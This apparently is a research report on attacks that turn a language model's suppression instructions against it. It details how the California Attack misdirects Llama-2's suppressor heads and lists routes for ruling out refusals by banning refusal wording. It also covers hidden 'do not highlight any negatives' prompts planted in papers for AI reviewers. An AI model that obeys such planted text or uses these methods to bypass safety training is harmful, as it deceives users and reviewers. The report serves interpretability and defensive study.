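# Attacks that exploit a language model's suppression instructions

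## What a suppression instruction is and how an attacker can use it

A suppression instruction tells a language model not to produce some word, phrase, topic or kind of response. Companies routinely include such instructions in their products, and models usually follow them. An attacker can sometimes exploit this to get a wrong, harmful or useless answer, either by adding a prohibition to the model's input or by placing carefully chosen harmless words near an existing prohibition.

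In a harmless example from *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told a small version of Llama-2, a chat model that Meta released that year, to reply truthfully with a single word and never to say "floor". They then had it complete a sentence about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. The model gave the correct answer, "California", a probability of 96.3%. Next they added two words to the start of the prompt, so that it described the model as an obedient assistant "from California". The probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, even though "floor" was still the only forbidden word, and the top answer became "San Francisco", which is not a state. The explanation depends on how a model carries out a ban, which this report covers later.

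### From text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

Here x_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

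Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Subtracting 4 from the highest logit lowers that token's probability to 10.7% and raises the runner-up's to 78.7%. Because the probabilities must sum to 100%, the model still outputs a token when one is suppressed, and most of the lost probability goes to the token that ranked next.

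Percentages are a poor scale for measuring these effects. Going from 99% to 99.9999% looks small, yet it takes about as large a change in the logit as going from 1% to 99%. Wang and colleagues therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), on which independent pieces of evidence for and against a word add up. In the bridge example, the probability of "California" starts at 96.3%, which gives odds of 0.963/0.037, or about 26, and a natural logarithm of 3.26. Adding the words "from California" lowers the probability to 17.7%, which gives odds of about 0.215 and a logarithm of −1.54. The log-odds therefore fall by 4.8. Wang and colleagues also prove that adding any amount c to one token's logit, with the others fixed, moves its log-odds by exactly c, so the two added words lowered the probability of "California" as much as subtracting 4.8 from its logit would have.

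The model computes the logits through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer uses that list to compute what it adds to it. Attention heads and feed-forward networks produce these additions. An attention head gives each position in the text so far a weight and copies information mainly from the positions with the largest weights, while a feed-forward network works on one position at a time. The Llama-2 model in the bridge example has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one feed-forward network. Together with the initial encoding of the token, that makes 1,057 components, and the model converts the sum of their contributions at the last position into logits.

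The residual stream is the sum of each component's contribution, so researchers can replace one component's contribution with the one it made on a different prompt and measure how much a word's log-odds change. This method let Wang and colleagues look for suppressor heads, which are attention heads that lower the probability of the word they attend to.

### Bans in ordinary use

The text that a chat product gives its model comes from several sources. The application's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before everything else. The user writes messages, and the text may also include search results, emails or uploaded files. Markers separate these parts, but the model processes everything as a single sequence of tokens.

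Suppression instructions can appear in any of those parts, and most are mundane. A bank may forbid its assistant to name competitors, and a firm that considers its system prompt a trade secret may forbid the model to reveal it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested several rules of the kind companies impose, including corporate tone guidelines and a rule against opening with "Certainly!".

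In an odder example, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the wording on his weblog (Willison (2026)). Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words more highly. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added the ban to Codex's instructions.

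A suppression instruction asks a model to avoid a word or concept but does not enforce the ban. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, distinguishes such instructions from two stronger measures: blocking the forbidden tokens during generation, and editing the model's internal representations to weaken the concept. With an instruction alone, the forbidden word stays in the vocabulary, and the model has to suppress it at each step. In the experiments of *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), researchers could often recover a prohibited concept from the model's internals even when the output avoided it. One possible explanation is that a model has to keep track of a concept to avoid it. If so, the model holds the information an attacker needs whenever the ban is in effect.

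Developers train other prohibitions into the model rather than putting them in the prompt. After the model has learned to predict text, they train it further on human preferences and on feedback from other AI systems, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls what this safety training teaches a model to avoid "restricted behaviours". Its mild example is telling someone which tools they need to cut down a stop sign, which GPT-4 refused to do at the time.

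Refusals have typical opening words, and the softmax must give those words a higher probability than the alternatives when the answer begins. An instruction that lowers their probability therefore makes a refusal less likely, even if it never mentions safety. Wei and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives. Developers train one model both to follow instructions and to refuse, and a prompt can make those goals conflict.

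### Who the attacker is

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they control, and two of its categories matter most here. An attacker with query access is the user, who can type anything into the product. Wei and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who sees only a chat window and can't change the system prompt or earlier messages. An attacker with resource control writes a web page, an email or a file and waits for somebody else's model to read it, without ever using the product themselves.

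The usual example of resource control is a job application. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in theirs that tells the model to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this works. Unlike a database, a language model can't keep commands and data strictly apart. It only predicts the next token, so a sentence in a CV can act as an order. David C doubts that anyone will fully fix this, although developers try to train models to rank their sources of instruction (an instruction hierarchy).

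"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are often confused, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak, in NIST's usage, is an attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output, typically its refusals. A prompt injection exploits the way an application joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one prompt. NIST calls it direct when the user supplies the text and indirect when a third party does. Because the first term describes the attacker's goal and the second describes how the text reaches the model, one attack can be both. For example, a hidden line on a web page may contain a jailbreak. The CV trick is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training does not forbid approving a candidate.

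The Golden Gate example doesn't clearly fit either position. Wang and colleagues edited the system prompt, which the developer controls. An outsider could edit it only if the application copied outside text into it, such as the home state from a user's profile. Some applications may well do this, but the experiment did not test one. It is therefore better evidence about how models suppress words than about how exposed real products are to attack.

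Attackers who control a resource the model reads have already used suppression instructions in practice. In July 2025, Lin counted 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, addressed to any AI system a reviewer might use (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Most of this text only demanded praise or acceptance, but four manuscripts also included the suppression instruction "do not highlight any negatives".

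The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

- *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) planted an order for a positive review with no negatives in 1,441 papers. The average AI rating rose by about 0.35, to 7.21, but the weaknesses in the reviews covered almost the same topics as before.
- In a small trial with two papers, *Publish to Perish* (2025) found that GPT-4o ignored the ban on negatives. Both papers already scored 8 or more without it, so there was little room for the demand for praise to show an effect.
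- *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) looked at papers that had scored badly. Hidden instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score for 96% of such papers from one conference and for only 26% from another, and they softened the criticism. The wording of the instruction mattered more than its position or how often it appeared.

The ban on criticism seems to have been the less effective half of these instructions. A review can list the same faults but describe them more gently, which would explain why the tone softened while the topics stayed the same. The reviewer's own request also matters, since the hidden prompts made no difference when Lin explicitly asked for critical comments.

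Instructions hidden in documents could still reach language models in 2026. Organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML hid instructions in submitted papers telling AI systems to use certain telltale phrases, and caught hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). These instructions requested phrases rather than forbidding them, but a hidden prohibition would reach the models the same way.

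### Ways to turn a ban against the model

An attacker in either position can try several routes, which differ in what the attacker has to control and in what comes out.

- *Suppressing the wrong word.* The attacker mentions the correct answer innocently in a prompt that already bans some other word, and the model pushes down the correct answer and gives a wrong one; Wang and colleagues named this the California Attack.
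- *Raising the forbidden word.* The attacker adds a prohibition that names the word they want, and the model becomes more likely to say it, as happened in 27% of the cases in which Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, saw a model break such a ban.
- *Ruling out refusal.* A user attaches to a harmful request a set of bans on the words and forms in which a model would decline, and a harmful answer takes the place of the refusal.
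- *Crowding refusal out with formats or other tasks.* The attacker decides the shape of the task, for instance a multiple-choice question with only harmful options or a long run of unrelated requests, and the model picks or explains a harmful option where it would have refused a plain question.
- *Degrading ordinary answers.* The attacker slips in a trivial ban, such as one on commas, and the answer comes back shorter and thinner, or a hidden line in a document forbids the model to use its search tool and it stops searching.

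Only some of the research on these routes began with attacks in mind. Wei and colleagues tried to break safety training, as did Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *When Choices Become Risks*, which studied the multiple-choice format. Rana measured how often a model breaks simple, well-meant bans. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that obeying such bans made answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive across seven models. An attacker could exploit either effect, but neither of these two papers tested an attack. A developer can also cause the same damage by accident with an ordinary suppression instruction.

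The usual measure for attacks on refusal is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. The rate was 1.0% when Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o 300 harmful questions in Chinese without answer options. Papers define success differently. Wei and colleagues count any response that stays on the topic of the harmful request, whether or not it is accurate. Chen and colleagues don't count a bare option letter, and they keep a second, stricter count of answers with concrete steps or details that would make the harm much easier to carry out. The attack by Wang and colleagues produces a wrong answer but nothing harmful, and they report the probability of the right word before and after the attack.

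## How a language model avoids a forbidden word

To see how a model carries out a ban, researchers need a task in which the ban clearly changes the answer, and a model whose internals they can inspect. In 2023, Wang and colleagues set up such a task for Llama-2-chat, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models are old now, but the study is still a good place to start because it traces a ban to individual attention heads, and because later work supports some of its findings and complicates others.

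### The forbidden fact task

All the prompts follow the template of the Golden Gate example. The system prompt instructs the model to give a truthful one-word answer and specifies a forbidden word. The user's message starts a factual sentence, such as "The mother tongue of Annick Alane is". The right answer is "French".

Wang and colleagues call a prompt competing when the model can't be truthful and also obey the ban, as happens when the template forbids "French". If the model can do both, as when the forbidden word is "Tamil" or "leaf", the prompt is non-competing. The ban has the same wording and position in both versions, so any difference in the answer has to come from the forbidden word.

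The dataset takes its facts from CounterFact, an existing collection of factual statements. It has 2,634 prompts, each with three possible forbidden words: the correct answer, a related wrong answer and an irrelevant word. Wang and colleagues applied two filters. The model had to give the correct answer a probability above 50% both when the wrong answer was forbidden and when the irrelevant word was. Forbidding the correct answer had to make its odds at least 100 times lower than under either of those bans.

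On the facts that passed, forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of about 1,100 on average in the 7B model, a mean drop of 3.055 in base-10 log-odds. The drop was larger in the bigger models, at 4.26 for the 13B version (about 18,000-fold) and 3.78 for the 70B version (about 6,000-fold). These averages are large partly because the second filter removed every fact on which the ban had little effect. They show how strongly the models suppress a word when a ban works, but not how often bans fail.

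### Tracing the suppression to 35 components

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which of the 7B model's 1,057 components carry the ban. Their method, first-order patching, swaps contributions between two versions of the same question:

1. Run the non-competing prompt, with "leaf" forbidden, and record what each component adds.
2. Run the competing prompt, with "French" forbidden, and record the same things.
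3. Take the sum from the first run, replace one component's contribution with its contribution from the second run, and compute the new log-odds of "French".
4. Subtract the original log-odds, and average the difference over all the facts.

As a formula, the importance of component i is

E[ LO_a( r_i(p_c) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(p_nc) ) − LO_a( Σ_j r_j(p_nc) ) ]

Here r_i(p) is component i's contribution on prompt p, p_c and p_nc are the competing and non-competing prompts, and a is the correct answer. LO_a converts a summed contribution into the log-odds of a, and E is the average over pairs of prompts. A strongly negative value means the component suppresses the correct answer a lot. Suppose swapping in one head's contribution lowers the probability of the correct answer from 96.3% to 90%. The natural log-odds fall from 3.26 to 2.20, so the head's score on that fact is −1.06.

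The method is "first-order" because it holds every other component fixed, ignoring how a change in one head would normally alter what later layers compute. This lets Wang and colleagues treat the components roughly as independent pieces of evidence whose log-odds add up. The approximation is decent for a few components, but when they patched many together, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. A head that only helps other heads find the forbidden word would score near zero, even if the ban depended on it. The ranking therefore identifies the components that directly suppress the word but can miss those that read the instruction.

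Wang and colleagues ranked all 1,057 components, then patched in the strongest ones together. The top 35 were enough to suppress the correct answer as much, on average, as a real ban does. Of these, 28 are attention heads and 7 are feed-forward networks (MLPs). The 13B and 70B models needed 36 and 34 components, although they have many more in total.

Among the other 1,022 components in the 7B model, some heads at the opposite end of the ranking raise the forbidden word's probability, which offsets part of the suppression. The 35 components match the net suppression that remains after this offset.

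### Suppressor heads

Researchers can study where an attention head attends separately from what it writes. The ten most important suppressor heads gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the rest.

To study what the heads write, Wang and colleagues looked at each head's OV circuit, the pair of weight matrices that determines its output when it reads a given token. They fed in tokens from the vocabulary and measured R(i→j), the amount by which the head raises token j after reading token i. The suppression score is the average of

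R(i→i) − R(i→j)

over pairs of different tokens i and j. If a head that reads "French" lowers "French" by 2 and leaves other words alone, those pairs contribute −2 to the average. A negative score thus means that the head tends to push down whatever it reads. The top ten heads had a mean score of −1.22, and the others averaged 0.12. Because the score comes from the weights, it describes a head's general tendency and doesn't depend on any particular ban.

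Individual components vary widely around these averages. The strongest suppressor, head 9 in layer 18, fits the description well, giving the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention and scoring −2.5. The twelfth-ranked component, a head in layer 31, gives the word 0.04% of its attention and scores only −0.4. A head in layer 19 has both higher attention to the word and a stronger suppression score than the layer 31 head, but isn't among the 35. The 13B model shows similar variation, with its second-ranked component giving the forbidden word 40.2% of its attention and its third-ranked only 1.04%. Attention and suppression scores are therefore useful but unreliable for identifying which components do the suppressing.

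It is also unclear how the heads find the forbidden word. A head sets its attention by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. Wang and colleagues paired queries from one run with keys from another. Queries from a prompt that banned the correct answer still matched the keys of a different forbidden word, and scrambling information about word position made little difference. The heads seem to respond to something that earlier layers attach to the forbidden word, rather than to a particular word or position. They also gave the forbidden word more attention when it was the correct answer than when it was a harmless word, so at least some of them must use more than the wording of the ban.

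Wang and colleagues could not fully work out the attention mechanism of even one suppressor head, and they compare the whole system to "messy heuristics". Heuristics can misfire, and Llama-2's heads sometimes block a word that isn't forbidden, which a program that checks each word against a list would never do. The California Attack exploits this mistake.

### Copy suppression without any ban

Models have heads that push down words even when nobody has forbidden anything. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war". The head acts in three steps:

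1. Earlier layers predict "love", because the word has already appeared and models tend to repeat what they have read.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it pushes down most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except attending to earlier words that the model is about to predict and pushing those words down. On ordinary web text, what was left reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Few components of a language model have been explained this completely, although the explanation doesn't cover when the head acts strongly or weakly.

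Copy-suppression heads closely resemble Llama-2's suppressor heads. Both kinds lower the probability of the word they attend to, and both attend to it more when the model is likely to say it. A plausible explanation is that chat training reuses copy suppression to obey bans, though neither study tested this.

Other work makes the idea more credible by showing that suppression is common. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) checked the heads of six models, including the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, for 20 relations between words, such as country to capital. A head could implement a relation by promoting the second word or by suppressing it. Of the heads that implemented any relation, 20% to 36% did some suppressing. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found heads that suppress a repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million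 and 1 billion parameters. During training, these models learned to copy names before they learned to suppress them.

The closest parallel in newer chat models is how they list answers without repeating any. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. To give a second city, the model must recall the country's cities and avoid the one it has already named. At each step, feed-forward networks raised the scores of all the correct answers, including those already given. In the last few layers, attention heads then attended to the earlier answers and lowered their scores, and the feed-forward networks strengthened this effect.

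Yan and Jia checked the last point by blocking attention to the earlier answers, which weakened the suppression coming from the feed-forward networks. A feed-forward network can't access the forbidden word's position directly, but it can amplify the output of the attention heads, which may also explain why 7 of the 35 components in Llama-2 are feed-forward networks.

Copy suppression requires only that a word appear earlier in the text and that the model be about to output it. This is useful to an attacker because no instruction has to name the word.

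### Where the replacement answer comes from

Wang and colleagues also found that when Llama-2 avoids a forbidden word, it gives its next likeliest answer that isn't a close variant of that word. For example, if its four likeliest answers under a harmless ban are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", it answers "Tennis" when the prompt forbids "Football". This happens because the suppressor heads make both the correct answer and its close variants less likely.

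This runner-up rule follows from the softmax, as long as the heads leave the other words alone. Lowering one logit does not change how the remaining words compare with one another. They all grow by the same factor:

p′(j) = p(j) × (1 − p′(a)) / (1 − p(a))

Here a is the suppressed answer, j is any other word, and the dash marks probabilities after suppression.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 96.3%, the runner-up 2% and all remaining words a total of 1.7%. As in the Golden Gate example, the odds of the correct answer start at about 26. A 1,000-fold cut lowers them to 0.026, a probability of 2.5%. The runner-up and the remaining words now share 97.5%, up from 3.7%, so each becomes about 26 times as likely.

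| | Before | After a 1,000-fold cut in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| Runner-up | 2.0% | 52.7% |
| All other words | 1.7% | 44.8% |

Software that always picks the most likely word will now output the runner-up every time, while software that samples will output it slightly more than half the time. If the runner-up were a variant of the correct answer, as "Futbol" is of "Football", the heads would lower its probability too, and the replacement would come from the words that share the remaining 1.7% of the probability.

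A much smaller reduction in the correct answer's odds would also put the runner-up first. The correct answer starts out 48 times as likely as the runner-up, so any reduction of more than 48-fold is enough. The two words added in the Golden Gate example cut the odds of "California" about 120-fold.

An attacker who can trigger suppression can often predict what the model will say. They ask the question without the trigger, cross out the correct answer and its variants, and see which remaining answer is most probable. Some programming interfaces report the probabilities of the top few words. If these aren't available, the attacker can ask repeatedly, since a model that samples would give an answer with a 2% probability about once in 50 attempts. The attacker has little freedom to choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the model determines the ranking. They would have to look for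 a question whose most probable wrong answer happens to suit them.

Wang and colleagues call the rule reliable but report no success rate. They tested it on one-word answers, using facts where the ban had a strong effect. A model writing a paragraph has more ways around a ban, such as describing the thing it can't name.

### What newer models do

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that only some attention heads suppress the forbidden word, but they find more opposition to that suppression inside the model than the Llama-2 results suggest. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told open models "do not mention X" and switched off attention heads one at a time. They found that 29.7% of the heads suppressed the forbidden word, 26.7% made it more likely and 43.7% were neutral. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were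 slightly later, around layers 12 to 17. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 28 heads in Llama-2, because switching off a head also changes everything downstream of it. First-order patching leaves out those changes, so switching heads off will flag more of them.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* compared a ban on a concept with an instruction to include it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ban slightly lowered average attention to the concept, but a few heads in the middle layers attended to it more, with the largest increase, 6.8 percentage points, in layer 14. This fits the idea of specialised heads, but the evidence is correlational, and nobody has shown that these heads carry out the ban. In Qwen2.5, Rana located opposing effects in the final layers, where attention pushes against the forbidden word and feed-forward networks push for it.

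Research on the word "not" casts more doubt on the runner-up rule. Negated questions and bans both require the model to give something other than its first answer, although "What is not the capital of Spain?" changes which answers are true, while "don't say Madrid" only changes which are allowed.

A language model could avoid a forbidden word by suppressing its first answer or by building up a representation of the opposite. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When a prompt contained "not gas", for example, attention in the middle layers promoted "solid". Another language model, used as a judge, found promoted words that fitted the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the original concept in just over 30%. If bans work in a similar way, the instruction itself helps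 promote the replacement word, so the model's original ranking of words is a weaker guide to what the replacement will be.

Zhou and colleagues also found heads in the later layers that overrode the negation after the model had processed it correctly. Llama-3.1 chose the right one of two candidate answers on 95.2% of plain prompts but on only 50.5% of negated ones. Blocking attention in the later layers raised its accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%.

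Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, traced where the new answer comes from in Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1. Three changes occur together when a question contains "not":

- Heads that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", weaken.
- Other heads strengthen the general category, so that the answer remains a city.
- A small set of neurons in the feed-forward networks promotes a favourite member of that category, such as "Paris".

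The first change resembles suppression, but it works by retrieving the answer less strongly instead of pushing it down afterwards. The third means that the replacement can be an answer the model habitually gives and need not be the runner-up for that question. An attacker could still predict such an answer, perhaps more easily than a runner-up, by asking a few negated questions and noting which answer recurs. When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type in 87% to 98% of cases, whereas Llama-2 replaced "California" with a city.

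More capable models still have trouble with "not". Yoon and colleagues tested eight models and found that each repeated between 37% and 71% of its correct answers when the question was negated, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they were confident of it, which suggests that negation can fail to suppress a strongly supported word.

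Models follow plain bans on words more reliably. *Don't Say It!* tested two open models on 194 Italian Taboo cards, each with a target word to describe and a list of words to avoid. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91.2% of cards when the prompt listed the forbidden words, compared with 34.0% when it didn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, followed the rules on 97.4% of cards with reasoning and 72.2% without. With reasoning on, it never used a forbidden word verbatim, and its few failures were related forms of one.

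A model that reasons before it replies can draft a description, check it for forbidden words and replace any it finds. The Llama-2 task did not allow this. The check comes after the suppression that Wang and colleagues measured, which takes place within the computation of a single word.

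## How the California Attack makes a model suppress the right answer

Llama-2's suppressor heads lower the probability of the words they attend to, so a ban works properly only if they attend to the forbidden word. In the California Attack, some of them attend to the right answer instead. The Golden Gate prompt bans only the word "floor", but it also includes the words "from California", so the heads can attend to the right answer, "California".

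### Finding the words to add

Wang and colleagues did not reach "from California" by trying phrases at random. They worked from the model's weights, which Meta had published. Building the attack takes four steps:

1. Search the vocabulary for the words that the suppressor heads attend to most. One of them, head 29 in layer 27 (L27H29), attends strongly to "California".
2. Choose a question to which one of those words is the right answer.
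3. Ban a word that the heads attend to only weakly, such as "floor".
4. Mention the right answer innocently somewhere else in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues call the third step the key to the attack. This is likely because a head's attention weights must sum to 100%, so the forbidden word, "floor", competes with "California" for attention. The head computes these weights from scores, using the same softmax function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose "California" has a score of 4, "floor" has a score of 2, and the exponentials of all the other words' scores add up to 40. The head then gives "California" 54% of its attention and "floor" 7%. If "floor" had a score of 6 instead, it would get 81% and "California" 11%, and the head would mostly suppress "floor", as it should.

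An attacker can also find target words by feeding the whole vocabulary through a head's OV circuit, which shows the words the head suppresses most strongly. Any of those words could be the answer to some question. Wang and colleagues found a second attack this way. Their prompt described Llama-2 as an assistant "to Trump" and asked who the 45th US president was. The model's top answer changed from "Trump" to "Great".

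Both searches require access to the model's weights. Against a closed model, an attacker would have to guess at words, or find words that work on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one.

### How strong the attack is

The added words cut the odds of "California" about 120-fold, leaving it with a probability of 17.7%. A real ban on the right answer cut its odds about 1,100-fold on average in the same model, which would have left "California" at around 2%. On a logarithmic scale, the attack is about two thirds as strong as the average ban (about 2 powers of ten against 3). The comparison is rough because the ban's average comes from facts selected for a large effect, while the attack is a single prompt that the researchers picked because it worked.

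A 120-fold cut changes the top answer, but software that samples from the model's probabilities would still give the right answer, "California", about once in six attempts.

"San Francisco" could have overtaken "California" even if it started with a low probability. The combined probability of all words other than "California" rose from 3.7% to 82.3%, a factor of about 22. If each word's probability grew by that factor, any answer that started above 0.8% would have overtaken "California". The added words may also have directly raised the probability of "San Francisco", since mentioning California makes Californian places more likely in general.

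### Which components lower "California"

Wang and colleagues tested whether the suppressor heads cause the fall by running the attack and restoring some components to their normal contributions. The table shows how far the right answer recovered, and the last column gives the share of the lost log-odds that was regained.

| Components restored | Probability of "California" | Odds | Log-odds recovered |
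|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 0.22 | 0% |
| Top suppressor head | 37.3% | 0.59 | 21% |
| Top three heads | 59.9% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Top three heads and four feed-forward networks | 94.3% | 16.5 | 91% |
| Prompt without the added words | 96.3% | 26 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues report that removing the top head's influence was enough to make "California" the most likely answer again. Because that head is only one of 1,024, the result is strong evidence that the attack works through the suppressor heads rather than through general confusion caused by an odd prompt.

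The four feed-forward networks account for about half of the recovery. They probably amplify the heads' suppression, as Yan and Jia found in Llama-3. But they could also be responding to some other effect of the added words, and restoring them doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Seven components therefore explain nearly all of the attack. For real bans, Wang and colleagues needed the top 15 components to reach about 80% of the effect. The attack may use a smaller part of the suppression mechanism, but some of this difference is expected because the figure for bans averages over many facts and the attack is a single prompt.

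The experiment doesn't show whether the ban on "floor" matters at all, because Wang and colleagues report no run in which the prompt contained "from California" but no ban. Copy suppression doesn't require a ban and could be happening here, since "California" appears in the prompt and is also the model's likely next word. The result may also have a more ordinary explanation. When asked where the bridge is, someone who has just said they are from California might take the state for granted and name the city. Llama-2 may have learned to do something similar from human conversation, using the suppressor heads.

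Comparing four prompts, with and without the ban and with and without the added words, would largely show whether the attack depends on the ban. With the ban present, the added words lowered the natural log-odds of "California" by 4.8. If they lowered the log-odds by only 1 without the ban, the ban would be responsible for most of the effect. If they lowered the log-odds by 4.8 either way, the attack would be a case of copy suppression, and a developer couldn't prevent it by removing bans from the system prompt. Adding "from Texas" instead would test whether the added word has to be the answer.

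### Where the attack works and where it fails

The attack also works on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, where Wang and colleagues banned "table" instead of "floor". They built other prompts of the same kind for the 7B and 13B models, but found none for the 70B version, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

They take these failures as a sign that larger models are harder to exploit. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. They made no concerted effort to attack the 70B model, which needed several high-end graphics processors and was poorly supported by their software, and they couldn't inspect OpenAI's models. In all three cases they looked for an attack without closely studying the model's internals, although that was how they had found the original attack. The 70B model also uses about as many components to suppress a word as the 7B model does (34 against 35), so the count gives no sign of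 a different design, though each component could still be more accurate.

Even on the 7B model, the attack works only sometimes, and Wang and colleagues call it "quite finicky". When they gave the same prompt to a copy of the model on a commercial hosting service, the model answered "Bay" instead of "San Francisco". They couldn't reproduce that answer on their own machines and suspect that the service assembles the prompt slightly differently.

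Their best guess is that "Bay" was the hosted copy's second choice, which would fit the rule that the runner-up replaces a suppressed answer. But when they replaced the forbidden word "floor" with "cat", also irrelevant to the question, the hosted copy answered "San Francisco". The rule can explain this only if the choice of forbidden word also reorders the other candidates. In that case, an attacker can't be completely confident of predicting the replacement from a clean run of the question.

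Wang and colleagues discovered late in the project that their analysis library had been converting Llama-2 incorrectly, which noticeably changed the model's logits. They repeated the work with corrected code and got essentially the same results, so a software fault is a less likely explanation for the attack.

"Forbidden Facts" doesn't report how many questions, forbidden words and added phrases were tried. It also gives no success rate, so the attack shows that this kind of error can happen in Llama-2 but not how often an attacker could cause it.

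### Does word suppression have a simple explanation?

Based on the attack, Wang and colleagues suggest that word suppression in Llama-2 may be computationally irreducible, a term the scientist Stephen Wolfram introduced for systems whose behaviour can be predicted only by running them. They reason that any faithful description of how the model suppresses words would have to account for oddities like the California Attack. If there are many such oddities, with no common pattern, the description can't be short. In their conference presentation, they say only that this "might" be true of some model behaviours, and elsewhere they call it a conjecture.

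Arditi, in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, drew the opposite conclusion from the same attack, arguing that the behaviour can't be wholly resistant to explanation. The paper had reported that suppressor heads attend to the correct answer more than to any other word, including the forbidden one. Anyone who knew this could predict that an innocent mention of the answer would lead the model to suppress it, and the researchers found that it did. The heuristic may be a bad one, Arditi argued, but by knowing about it we learn something true about how the model works and what it will do next.

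Tony Wang, one of the paper's authors, replied that it depends on what counts as understanding. He said Arditi was "entirely correct" if it means predicting some interesting aspects of the model's behaviour. But Wang thought the attack was evidence against the possibility of a description that always gives the model's most likely next word and fits into a 100-page paper. He did not believe that 100 pages could hold the rule for when the attack works and when it fails.

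Wang also corrected the passage that Arditi had relied on. The team had searched exhaustively for whatever the heads attend to most and built the prompt from the results, rather than deducing the attack from a general tendency to attend to correct answers. The paper now explains that the attack works because some heads suppress anything they attend to, and a prompt can get them to attend to a word that isn't forbidden.

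On the corrected account, the attack works only for answers that a suppressor head happens to attend to. This fits the attack's unreliability much better than the original account, which implied that an innocent mention of any correct answer should trigger it. An attacker who wanted a wrong answer to one particular question might well find no head that can be misdirected that way.

The correction weakens Arditi's example but not the main argument. The search was worth doing only because the researchers already knew that the heads suppress whatever they attend to, and it led them to a failure that ordinary testing would probably have missed. Hardly any behaviour of a large model would meet Wang's stricter standard. Even the unusually complete account of copy suppression by McDougall and colleagues reproduces 76.9% of what a single head does in a much smaller model, so imperfect prediction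 is weak evidence about word suppression in particular.

The California Attack refutes only the rule that Llama-2 suppresses only the forbidden word. A longer rule that lists the words each head attends to might still cover most cases, but nobody has tried to write one. Wang and colleagues count their failure to find an attack on larger models as evidence against irreducibility, since those models may suppress words more cleanly.

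### What is known about later models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the California Attack, or a similar attack on any model released in 2025 or 2026. Whether current models have the same weakness is unknown. Some later research is relevant to whether the components of the attack exist elsewhere.

The closest support comes from a study of prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Certain attention heads help the model give the true answer anyway. They could do this by singling out the false statement or by suppressing whatever the prompt has already mentioned. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three earlier papers on the question and favored the second explanation. Strengthening these heads could also make the model less likely to state correct facts. This resembles the California Attack, where normally helpful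 heads suppress the right answer because it appears in the prompt.

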